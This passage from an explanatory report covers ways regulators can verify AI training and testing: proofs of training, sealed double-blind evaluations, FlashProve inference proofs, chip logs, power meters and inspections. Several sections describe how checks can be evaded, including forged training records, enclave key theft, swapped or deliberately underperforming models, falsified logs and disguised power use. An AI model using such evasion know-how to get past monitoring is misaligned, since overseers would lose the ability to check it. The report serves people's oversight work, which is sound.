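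Fang and colleagues also tested a fix that adjusts the tolerance to the size of each change. It stopped every forgery known at the time, but they couldn't prove that it would stop new ones, and they concluded that doing so would require a better theory of how neural networks learn. A regulator could reasonably use the scheme to catch mistakes and careless fraud, but shouldn't rely on a passed check to rule out fraud by a capable developer.

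Without rounding differences, the verifier could require an exact match, and a forger would have no tolerance to exploit. *Hawkeye* is a 2026 attempt to reproduce the differences that chips introduce. It describes a 2024 proposal by Srivastava and colleagues to round intermediate results so that errors don't accumulate. Even with an exact match, the verifier could miss a false interval that it didn't sample, and the developer would have to record its chips and software in more detail.

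The scheme was designed to stop a thief from claiming to have trained a stolen model. Regulators also have to deal with a frontier developer that did train its model but might lie about how, most likely by claiming it used less computing or different data. To get below a threshold of 10^26 operations, for instance, the developer could leave out the first stage of training and present the resulting model as its starting point. The rule in the first step would expose this, because weights that have already learned something don't look random, so the developer would have to supply a proof for the earlier stage too. If Nesov is right that both OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining from earlier checkpoints, a proof for one of their current models might need a chain of proofs going back several models.

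### Checking the declared data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) present checks designed to work even against a developer that can devote as many resources to deception as to training. The developer gives the verifier its data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier tests whether that data and code could have produced those checkpoints.

In one safeguard, the developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the result to generate both the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the text. Changing one character would produce a completely different order, so the developer doesn't know where a batch of text will fall until it has fixed all the data. It therefore can't design a batch to push the weights in a convenient direction.

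The main test uses the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. For any passage, the verifier subtracts the model's loss on the passage from its average loss on text it never trained on. Suppose the average is 3.00 and the loss on a passage is 2.98 before the model trains on it and 2.90 immediately afterwards. The difference rises from 0.02 to 0.10, which suggests that the model trained on the passage in that interval. The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the training text.

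Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on published models with up to a billion. The new tests took 1.3% as much computing as the training, which would cost about $1.8 million for a run of 10^26 operations. The tests detected records that joined two different runs, fake checkpoints, and data that the developer falsely claimed to have used.

Secretly added data is harder to find, because the verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added 5% of undeclared computer code to one interval, the memory test didn't detect it. But the weights had moved unusually far, and a rerun confirmed the discrepancy. A developer that added a modest amount of data to only a few intervals could escape detection. The scheme also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which is a serious limitation for frontier models. In reinforcement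 learning, the model generates much of its own training data, so the data can't be fixed in advance.

The small size of the experiments is another reason for caution. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 operations, so a run of 10^26 is about 15 million times larger. Encouragingly, Choi and colleagues found that the memory effect becomes clearer in larger models.

### Checking during training

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) removes the need to store thousands of checkpoints. Its software records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, along with a hash of the data, in a signed chain. The fingerprint at the end of one update must match the one at the start of the next. The software also repeats a random 1% of the updates during training.

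A single false update has only a 1% chance of being in that sample, but if there are 300, the software has about a 95% chance of repeating at least one. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the method detected both undeclared additions and omissions, with near certainty when the amounts were large enough to meaningfully poison a model. When the work was split between processors, the method made training take at most 19% longer. At that rate, the developer of a $140 million model would pay up to $27 million extra. That is far more than Choi's tests would cost, though the verifier would have much less to do.

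The weak point is the program that signs the chain. It runs on the trainer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy or alter it. They hide its inner workings to make both difficult. The assumption seems fair for their intended use, academics competing on a public leaderboard, but a frontier developer could have a team of security engineers spend months trying to do either. Running the program in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor, would replace that assumption with trust in the chip's maker.

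### Proving every step without a rerun

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a verifier check the training without rerunning it, relying on a trusted program, or seeing the data or the weights. Such a proof is much harder to produce than a proof of one answer from a finished model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training takes a long time, often involves randomness, and is orders of magnitude more complex, with every step depending on the last.

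The first systems handled tiny models. *zkDL* (2023) introduced a system that, according to Liu and Sharma, proves an update of a model with 10 million parameters in less than a second. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presented Kaizen, which combines the proofs of all the training steps into one short proof. For an image classifier that also had 10 million parameters, Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one step on 16 images, and the verifier took about a tenth of a second.

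Xia and colleagues report the resources newer systems need for low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to a language model without changing the original weights.

| System | What it proves | Model size | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| VFT | One fine-tuning step | Not stated | 17 to 31 seconds, on two to four processors |

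These systems can handle models a thousand times larger than Kaizen's, but VeriLoRA still takes about 1,000 times as long to prove a training step as to perform it. At that ratio, proving a full run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 billion. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would need 33 days to train the model and about 90 years to produce the proof. The ratio could be higher for full training, which changes all the weights. The proof would have to become 10,000 times cheaper to add only 10% to the cost of training.

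The proofs are slow partly because AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while the proofs use 31- to 256-bit numbers. The proofs must also account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, though not all at once. Better hardware will help, but Xia and colleagues found no single bottleneck. Once engineers speed up one part of the calculation, another usually becomes the slowest.

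Rounding is also a problem for these proofs. The systems that Xia and colleagues measured convert a model to whole numbers before proving anything, so they don't prove the rounded arithmetic that a frontier developer used. Theorists have started to design proofs for that kind of arithmetic, as in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026). With today's tools, though, a developer would have to change how it trains to get a proof.

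*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, because the verifier has to know which procedure the proof is about. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, so it is unlikely to publish a proof that describes its training methods, though it might give one to a regulator in confidence.

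Peigné and colleagues argue that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is still possible, but reruns look much more practical for the near future. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design for checking AI computing between parties that don't trust each other, makes reruns in isolated rooms the first choice, with zero-knowledge proofs as a second option "if and when they mature". Under either option, the developer commits to its records before the verifier picks a random sample. Commitments take so little effort to make that a regulator could require them now, before anyone has settled how to check them. Inspectors could then choose their samples years later, and the developer couldn't rewrite its records in the meantime.

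### Proving the result of training

Some researchers prove a property of the finished model instead of proving each training step. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to prove that a model is close to an optimum for its training data. The computation needed for the proof doesn't grow with the number of training steps. The method works best for simple models with a single optimum. A large neural network has many points where training could settle, and being near one of them doesn't show how the model was trained or how much computing the training took.

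*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a developer to prove a model's loss on a set of texts chosen by an auditor. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, because a developer that knew the texts beforehand could train the model to do well on them. For a passage of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second.

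This method could let outsiders check figures like OpenAI's pretraining losses without access to the models. At the speed Liang and colleagues measured, proving the 13-billion-parameter model's loss on a million tokens would take 71 hours on one processor. If the time grows in proportion to the model's size, a 500-billion-parameter model would need about 2,700 hours, or $5,500 at $2 an hour. An assessor inside OpenAI could measure the same loss for about $25, but the public would have to trust the assessor. The method requires the auditor to know the model's architecture, which frontier developers usually keep secret. Proving the loss also doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

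### The origin of one declared model

If proofs of training were inexpensive to produce and impossible to forge, a developer could prove that a particular set of weights came from random starting values through a stated series of steps on committed data. A regulator could count the operations in those steps and compare the total with a legal threshold. Anthropic, for example, could show that a specific Claude model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders currently have to take Kaplan's word for this. A regulator could also check whether the data included a particular text, such as a manual for building a weapon.

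The compute count would cover only the training in the proof. It would leave out any earlier attempts the developer abandoned. If the developer used a large private model to write training data for a small one, the small model's proof would include that text as ordinary data, without the computing that produced it. A proof of reinforcement learning would also have to include the results of outside tools, such as a web search, without verifying them.

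A perfect proof also would not show what the model can do, because neither pretraining loss nor the number of operations can replace a test of its abilities. It would not show that the company's staff use the model in the proof either, though an inspector could check this by comparing that model's hash with the hash of the model on the company's servers.

Such a proof would do even less to show that the company has no other model. To rule out another model, an inspector has to account for the company's chips. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes one way to do this, by testing whether a data centre's work has a property that serving customers naturally has and frontier training can't have.

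## Sealed evaluations and proofs of which model answered

Proving that a particular model gave a particular answer takes far less computation than proving how a model was trained, because a proof of training has to cover months of computing. It would also rule out one of the simplest ways to cheat in a regulator's test, which is to let a safer or weaker model answer the questions. Secrecy makes this difficult, because the developer doesn't want to hand over its weights and the tester may not want to hand over the questions.

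If a tester sends questions through a company's ordinary interface, the company can read them. The questions may then end up in a later model's training data, even by accident, which would make that model's score less meaningful. A government may also have questions about weapons that it can't show a company. The tester could keep its questions private by running the model on its own computers, but Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator frontier weights for this purpose.

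### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outsiders had tested one of its models without either side seeing the other's secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first such test of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model that had been on sale for a year.

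| Party | Role | What it kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Supplied the model, which ran in Google's cloud | The weights and some of the code that runs them |
| MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium | Supplied unused questions from its AILuminate safety benchmark | The questions |
| AVERI, a nonprofit that studies AI auditing | Ran the first test and graded the answers | The questions and answers |
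| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Ran a second test with its own questions | The questions and answers |
| OpenMined, a nonprofit software developer | Supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the tests | Nothing |

AVERI drew its questions from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The questions tested for harmful answers on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, while Singapore's tested for content that is harmful in that country's context. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its test, gave Google a confidential report and took no payment. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how well the model performed.

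Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried the same approach in 2024. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the test used only public material (the old model GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset), so neither side risked revealing a secret.

### How an enclave proves which program it ran

Whoever owns a computer can normally read its memory and change its software. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor, is supposed to prevent the owner from doing either. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that no software can read. The chip also signs a statement identifying the software running in the enclave, and an outsider can check that statement.

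1. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the application.
3. The tester sends a new random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the hashes and a public key that the enclave has just created for this session.
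4. The tester checks the signature against the maker's certificate, and checks the random number to make sure that the report isn't an old one. The tester then compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
5. If everything matches, the tester uses the session's public key to set up an encrypted connection and sends the questions. Only that enclave can decrypt them.

If Google had changed one line of the program to save a copy of the questions, the hash would have changed and the tester would have known not to send them. But a hash only identifies a program, so somebody still has to read the source code to check that it is harmless, then build the program from that code to confirm that the hash matches.

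In a double-blind test, each side may also want to hide some of its code from the other. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if those parts use only operations from an approved list. The list contains basic steps, such as adding arrays of numbers, that can't send data anywhere. Software in the enclave checks that the hidden parts comply, each side reads the rest, and the program runs only when both have approved it. A developer can hide how its model works this way, and the tester can still be confident that the hidden code won't leak the questions.

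### What AVERI still had to trust

The pilot did not fully achieve this design. Rewriting Google's code to use only public operations would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. The enclave's operating system is open source, but outsiders can't rebuild the exact version and compare hashes, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation report.

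Google therefore owned the model, ran the data centre, supplied code that AVERI couldn't read and checked the evidence. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to defeat an enclave. That is true only if outsiders can check the software and the attestation themselves. AVERI couldn't, so its protection against Google depended partly on Google's honesty. Google's weights were safer because AVERI didn't control the machine. Google had little reason to cheat over a cheap, year-old model. For a secret frontier model, a regulator could rent the enclave from a different cloud company and verify the signatures itself.

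The sealed environment adds less than 5% to the computing, a figure from Nvidia's measurements, not from the pilot. The main obstacle was legal agreements and code review. If two engineers and a lawyer each spent a month on these at an assumed $200 an hour, the work would cost about $96,000, while renting an H100 chip costs about $50 a day. AVERI's test needed only one such chip. A frontier model needs many, with encrypted connections between them, which the team has not yet tried.

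Sealing a test also restricts the tester. Both sides must approve every change to the test code, so a tester who notices something odd can't immediately try a new approach. Giving an AI agent internet access would create a way for secrets to leak. Sealed testing therefore suits a fixed list of questions much better than open-ended testing of agents.

Governments are nevertheless interested. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced a joint research agreement between the US government's testing centre and OpenMined. An Illinois law may create more demand. MINT Research reports that the law, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits from 2028.

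### Physical attacks and the makers' keys

Someone who can open the server may be able to defeat the protections of a sealed evaluation. In 2025 several academic teams demonstrated this on Intel and AMD processors by placing an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory. Some teams recovered the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can sign a report that the approved program is running in a genuine enclave while running a different program outside one.

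Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand attackers with physical access to the machine. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's declared protection for the H100 similarly excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

An ordinary cloud customer can accept this risk, because a cloud company has little to gain from attacking its customers' machines. A regulator faces more risk if the developer owns the machine, because the developer has physical access and a reason to cheat. The regulator could insist on a machine in a building that neither side controls, or seal the server and watch it during the test.

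Even a well-guarded enclave depends on the chip maker's keys. AVERI's test used an Intel processor and an Nvidia chip, so it relied on both companies. If a maker's certification keys leaked, or a government forced the maker to certify a false key, outsiders could no longer tell a genuine enclave from an imitation. A maker can cancel a compromised chip's certificate, but only after learning that the chip was compromised. Both companies are American, so a foreign government might reasonably hesitate to rely on them to check an American developer's claims.

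### FlashProve

A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in the chip maker or in whoever guards the building. On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. FlashProve lets a developer commit to a model and then prove that a response came from that model, without revealing the weights.

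FlashProve needs a version of the model that calculates entirely in whole numbers, because a proof needs a single right answer and ordinary rounded arithmetic doesn't guarantee one. The developer commits to this version's weights once. For each request, it runs the model and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights generate the given token from the given text. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof. Pogorelec (2026) gives the main figures in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

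| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Model | Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 17 billion |
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Added cost | About 72 times the GPU time of ordinary use, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
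| Time to verify a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |

This is a large improvement. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary use. At $2 an hour for an H100, one FlashProve proof costs about half a cent. Proving every reply would still be far too expensive. Anthropic spent an estimated $2.7 billion on running models for customers in 2025, and proving all of their replies would have cost 72 times that, or $194 billion. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the cost of running the models. If the company first commits to all its replies, a checker can choose which ones the company must prove.

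FlashProve proves less than the headline suggests. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a rival system, points out that by default a proof checks only one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choice among likely tokens that chatbots normally make, and it accepts a truncated reply as complete. Its limit of 1,024 tokens also rules out long tasks, such as the British institute's network simulation.

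The whole-number model doesn't exactly match the original either. Solberg reports that the whole-number model's most likely token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Sable has a similar problem, but it proves whole replies, including the random choices, with up to 16,384 tokens of context for models with about 30 billion parameters. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Sable's proofs also leak information, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so a developer couldn't safely use it for a secret model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes an attempt to prove whole replies while keeping the weights hidden.

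Anthropic's team used Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol rejects false statements and hides the weights. According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working program all describe the same system, so a person has to compare them.

### Rerunning the answer

A checker who has the weights can run the model again. The results won't match exactly because of rounding, so the checker needs a way to distinguish harmless differences from a different model. In *TOPLOC*, the company stores a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations, and the checker compares it with a rerun. In tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. A later method, Activation-DiFR, can detect that a company has rounded a model's weights to four bits. With two output tokens, it ranks a rounded model as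 more suspicious than an unmodified one over 99.9% of the time.

| Method | Added computing | Does the checker need the weights? | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by hardware | Under 5% | No | The chip makers, the software and the guards |
| Recomputation | One rerun for each reply checked | Yes | That the tolerance is too tight for a cheat to exploit |
| FlashProve | 72 to 94 times for each reply proved | No | The cryptography and the verifying program |

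Researchers are also trying to make proofs faster by accepting weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method with zkLLM, an earlier system that took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The new method commits to all the intermediate values in about 6 milliseconds and then reveals a small selection for checking. It relies on the assumption that a different model would produce recognisably different values, which is weaker than a cryptographic guarantee. Each proof also reveals a few of the weights.

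Attestation on a well-guarded machine looks like the most practical way to run a full test of a secret model today. FlashProve is better suited to multiple-choice tests, where the answer can be a single token. At its measured speed, one H100 could prove the answers to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each in about 2.6 hours, for about $5. Proofs for a frontier model that uses more parameters per token would take longer.

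### Registering a model at its first internal use

Proving which version of a model is running is one of the most promising uses of these methods. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a research meeting, calls it technically tractable and commercially useful, partly because developers want to know whether an insider has tampered with their models. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose using enclaves to run safety benchmarks and to show users that they are using a compliant model. A regulator could apply the same idea inside a company.

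Suppose the law requires a company to register a model on the day staff outside the training team first use it. On 1 March the company gives its staff Model A, hashes the weights and sends the hash to the regulator, who learns nothing about the weights from it.

On 10 May the regulator tests the model. The company loads the weights into an enclave, where a program that both sides have approved hashes them again and includes the result in the attestation. The regulator compares this hash with the one from March. If they match, the regulator sends the questions, and the program runs them on those weights and returns encrypted answers.

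This shows whether the company swapped the model. A safer checkpoint would have a different hash from Model A, even if the two shared a product name and were only one training step apart. Officials would also have known from the hashes that the two British tests of Mythos Preview used different weights.

FlashProve could provide the same link without an enclave, but it would commit to the whole-number version of the model, while staff would probably use the ordinary one. The company would have to show that the whole-number version came from the ordinary one. It could do so by running a fixed conversion program once in an enclave and having the program report the fingerprints of both versions.

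The match doesn't show that staff are still using Model A in May, so the company would have to register again whenever it gave them new weights. To check that it did, a regulator could have the company commit to its log of internal replies every day, pick 300 replies at random, and have an enclave rerun them on the registered weights. If 1% of the logged replies came from an unregistered model, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The hash proves only that Model A existed by 1 March. Staff might have been using it since January, which access logs or an employee could reveal.

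Weak elicitation can also produce a low score even when the hash matches. The company could deliberately lower the score without changing the hash of the weights by altering the code that runs the model, for example to limit how long it reasons or add a hidden instruction to be unhelpful. The regulator would therefore have to inspect that code, which AVERI could do only in part, and register the staff's prompts and tools along with the weights. FlashProve would expose a hidden instruction, because its proof covers the exact text that the model received, but not a reply that the company had cut short.

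Registration also does not reveal a model that the company never registered. The company could submit Model A honestly to every test while its researchers used a stronger Model B, and every hash would match. The registration duty would at least make the concealment a clear offence, so an investigator would only have to show that staff had used Model B, not that it was dangerous. To find Model B without a tip from an employee, the regulator would have to look for the chips it runs on.

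## Inspecting data centres for undeclared training

While staff train or use an unregistered model, its weights are in the memory of machines in a data centre, often for weeks. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model, proposes a way for inspectors to find such a model. Shavit wanted a method that governments could use on companies at home and countries could use on each other.

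### Fingerprints in the chips

The scheme has five steps.

1. A government keeps a register of advanced AI chips and their owners.
2. From time to time, each chip hashes the model weights in its memory and stores the hash in a log.
3. A company that trains a large model keeps a record of the run, including its data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the register and read their logs.
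5. For every hash in those logs, the owner must produce weights that give the same hash, along with the record of the training run they came from. Inspectors then test that record, for instance with proof-of-learning.

Suppose an inspector finds a hash that a chip logged on 12 March. Companies split large models across many chips, so the hash covers only one piece of a model. If the chip was training a declared model, the owner can produce that piece from, say, step 48,000 of the run, and the inspector moves on once the hashes match. If the chip was training an undeclared model, no declared run will contain a matching piece. The owner can't substitute a made-up piece either, because its hash wouldn't match.

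Inspectors could use the same log to find an undeclared model that staff were running but not training, because a chip has to hold a model's weights to do either.

The scheme works only if the register is complete and owners can't alter the logs. Chips would have to refuse any firmware (their built-in software) the manufacturer had not signed, and show signs of damage if opened. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write that the tamper-resistant monitoring firmware these methods need does "not yet exist". The register would also omit chips sold before it began. Those chips will matter less as newer ones overtake them, but a company could train on them for years.

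### How many chips to check

If a fraction *f* of the registered chips took part in an undeclared run, the chance that *n* random checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 5% of a developer's chips took part in an undeclared training run, 59 random checks would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 0.1% took part, inspectors would need about 2,995 checks for the same chance. The number of checks depends on the fraction of chips involved and hardly at all on the size of the fleet, so sampling is practical even for very large companies. Outside estimates of Anthropic's fleet would not reveal an undeclared run of 10^26 operations on 1.8% of its chips, but 165 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding it. If each check took two engineers an hour, at an assumed $200 an hour each, 165 checks would cost $66,000 and 2,995 would cost about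 $1.2 million.

The formula assumes that every chip in the run logged at least one hash, so Shavit's own calculation also includes how often chips log them. A chip that logs one hash a week on average, at random times, will almost certainly log one if the run uses it for 90 days, but has only a 35% chance of doing so if the run uses it for three days. A company would gain nothing by moving the run to new chips every three days, because the run would then leave traces on many more chips.

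Lost records are a bigger practical problem. Researchers run thousands of small experiments, and some crash before anyone saves the weights. If the company can't explain one honest hash in 1,000, inspectors who read one hash from each of 2,995 chips will find about three innocent mismatches, which is as many as they would expect from a hidden run on 0.1% of the chips. The 2026 working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* therefore proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch until they can attribute it to a fault or to cheating.

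### Chips outside the sample

Suppose a company registers 100,000 chips and trains its undeclared model on 9,000 others in an unlisted building. None of the registered chips took part, so *f* is zero and inspectors have no chance of detecting the training, however many registered chips they check. At 35% of peak speed, 9,000 chips of the kind in the earlier examples could perform 10^26 operations in about a year. They would draw roughly 13 megawatts, less than a tenth of the power of one OpenAI building in Abilene, so satellite analysts could easily overlook the building.

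Such chips might be smuggled. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's CSET, describes large-scale smuggling that undermines American export controls and assesses ways to verify where chips are. A register built from sales records would list a smuggled chip under the wrong owner or in the wrong country.

A company could also rent chips abroad, a workaround that the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) mentions. The brief describes a partial remedy, which would work only in countries that take part. Developers would notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and cloud companies would check the notification before supplying the computing.

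Altered logs reduce the effective value of *f*. If 5% of the chips took part but the company falsified the logs on 90% of those, only 0.5% of the chips would still have logs showing the run, and inspectors would need 598 checks instead of 59. If it falsified the logs on all of them, checking more logs would not reveal the run.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem of undeclared computing into accounting for everything that known data centres do and establishing that nobody has hidden ones. Chip logs address only the first. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own checks of code and algorithms, but notes that monitoring would probably cover the chips in all the largest data centres. Anyone cheating would then at least have to use smaller and slower facilities.

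### What is ready now

Most later work concerns agreements between rival states, where a government with excellent hackers and its own chip industry may own the data centre. In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that companies will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

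| Method | How soon it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Immediately | Shows where chips are but not what they compute |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | With little preparation | Depends on how many people know and whether they will talk |
| Devices outside the chips, such as network taps and power meters | Perhaps several months to build and install, but longer to make secure | A capable cheat could probably get round today's versions |
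| New monitoring features inside chips | Several years | Owners must replace old chips and trust the manufacturer |

The first row comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which proposes first excluding chips that can't support a large training run, so that inspectors don't waste time on personal computers. The judgement about staff comes from Baker and colleagues, and the times for the two kinds of device come from Harack and colleagues. Baker and colleagues warn that it will probably be possible to circumvent both kinds of device until researchers make substantial progress.

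New chip features take the longest because engineers have to design them, factories have to produce the chips, and companies have to install enough of them to matter. A foreign government would then have to trust a chip whose full structure nobody can check without destroying it.

Expert estimates of what it would take to build hardware that rival states could rely on range from tens of millions of dollars and two years to "total impossibility", according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The 2026 working draft sets a design target of adding less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, to the cost of the monitored hardware. For a one-gigawatt data centre costing $38 billion, even 1% could mean a few hundred million dollars. Nobody has yet built the system at that scale.

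### Power meters

Researchers have recently made the most progress with power meters, which inspectors can attach to a building's supply without trusting its chips. In training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so a data centre's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting this rhythm, tested on simulated readings. The method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

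The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale training, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same loss by 93% to 267%. If the same increase applied to a $140 million run, hiding it would raise the cost to between $270 million and $514 million. No one has yet repeated the test with measurements from a real data centre.

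A meter of this kind would be most useful at a site that a company says it uses only to serve customers. At a developer's research site, it would detect training almost constantly, and most of that training would be declared.

Sensors on individual chips give more detail. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that records a chip's normal declared work and flags anything that looks different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce about 114 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would also have to supervise the original recording, because the monitor can miss hidden training if the recording already contains some.

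Measuring the amount of hidden computing is harder than detecting it. In tests on Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's peak capacity for its declared kind of arithmetic. When inspectors could also rerun declared work and impose other restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9%. On the 100,000 chips in the earlier example, 5.9% of peak capacity over 90 days is about 4.6 × 10^25 operations, so a company could still hide a run more than four times the size of the European threshold.

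### Inspecting records and staff

Inspectors can also read the company's own records without examining its hardware. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, August 2026) calls its version of this "whole-lab inspection". Inspectors would work in the company's offices and data centres, question employees, and have read-only access to messages, code, work logs and data on how the company uses its chips. The article argues that this needs no new technology, because companies already keep most of these records to manage their own work.

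Computing logs are the best place to start. In 90 days, 100,000 chips supply 216 million chip-hours, and a training run of 10^26 operations uses roughly 70 million chip-hours. To hide such a run, the company must either leave about a third of its capacity unexplained or record the run under a false name. An inspector should sample chip-hours at random instead of jobs, because one hidden run among 200,000 jobs is easy to miss but accounts for about a third of the chip-hours. Eight random draws have about a 96% chance of including it. The inspector then has to read the code and output behind each draw closely enough to recognise a false description.

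AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors use the company's AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search the records. Outside agents seem much safer, because a company with something to hide would control its own agents. Inspectors can also interview staff about anything unclear in the logs, such as why a project changed its name. But Baker and colleagues point out that the usefulness of interviews depends on how well people can lie, and a company could assign a secret project to a small, loyal team.

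Hardware and records fail in different ways, so each is a useful check on the other. A randomly inspected chip may hold weights that are missing from the job log, and a cloud bill may include chips that are missing from the register. Arms control provides a precedent for long-term physical inspection. AMC Insights (2026) recounts how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. A resident team of thirty at an AI company would cost $9 million a year, assuming $300,000 each. Unlike the inspectors at Votkinsk, they would have to examine the computing work, because a trained model can be sent out over a network.

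### A regulator's right of entry

A national regulator can demand records from a company, its cloud suppliers and its landlords, question staff under oath, and prosecute people who lie or destroy evidence, so it mostly doesn't need the tools designed for verification between rival states. The company usually buys its chips from someone else, so it would need the manufacturer's help or a serious security flaw to install false firmware. But Google designs its own TPU chips, so a regulator should be more cautious about relying on logs from those.

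The regulator needs a right to enter data centres, which none of the three reporting laws expressly provides. The law should allow unannounced visits and let inspectors choose the chips and records they examine. It should also cover buildings that the developer rents, and require owners to preserve logs from the day the law takes effect. The US Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. A judge can issue one based on a neutral inspection plan, without evidence of a specific violation, and a random draw from a chip register should meet that standard.

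Detection deters undeclared training only if the penalties are large enough. The working draft on mutually trusted chips applies a rule from cryptography that secret cheating is deterred when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the expected gain. A 95% chance of California's maximum fine of $1 million would hardly discourage a company from hiding a $140 million training run, but a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover might.

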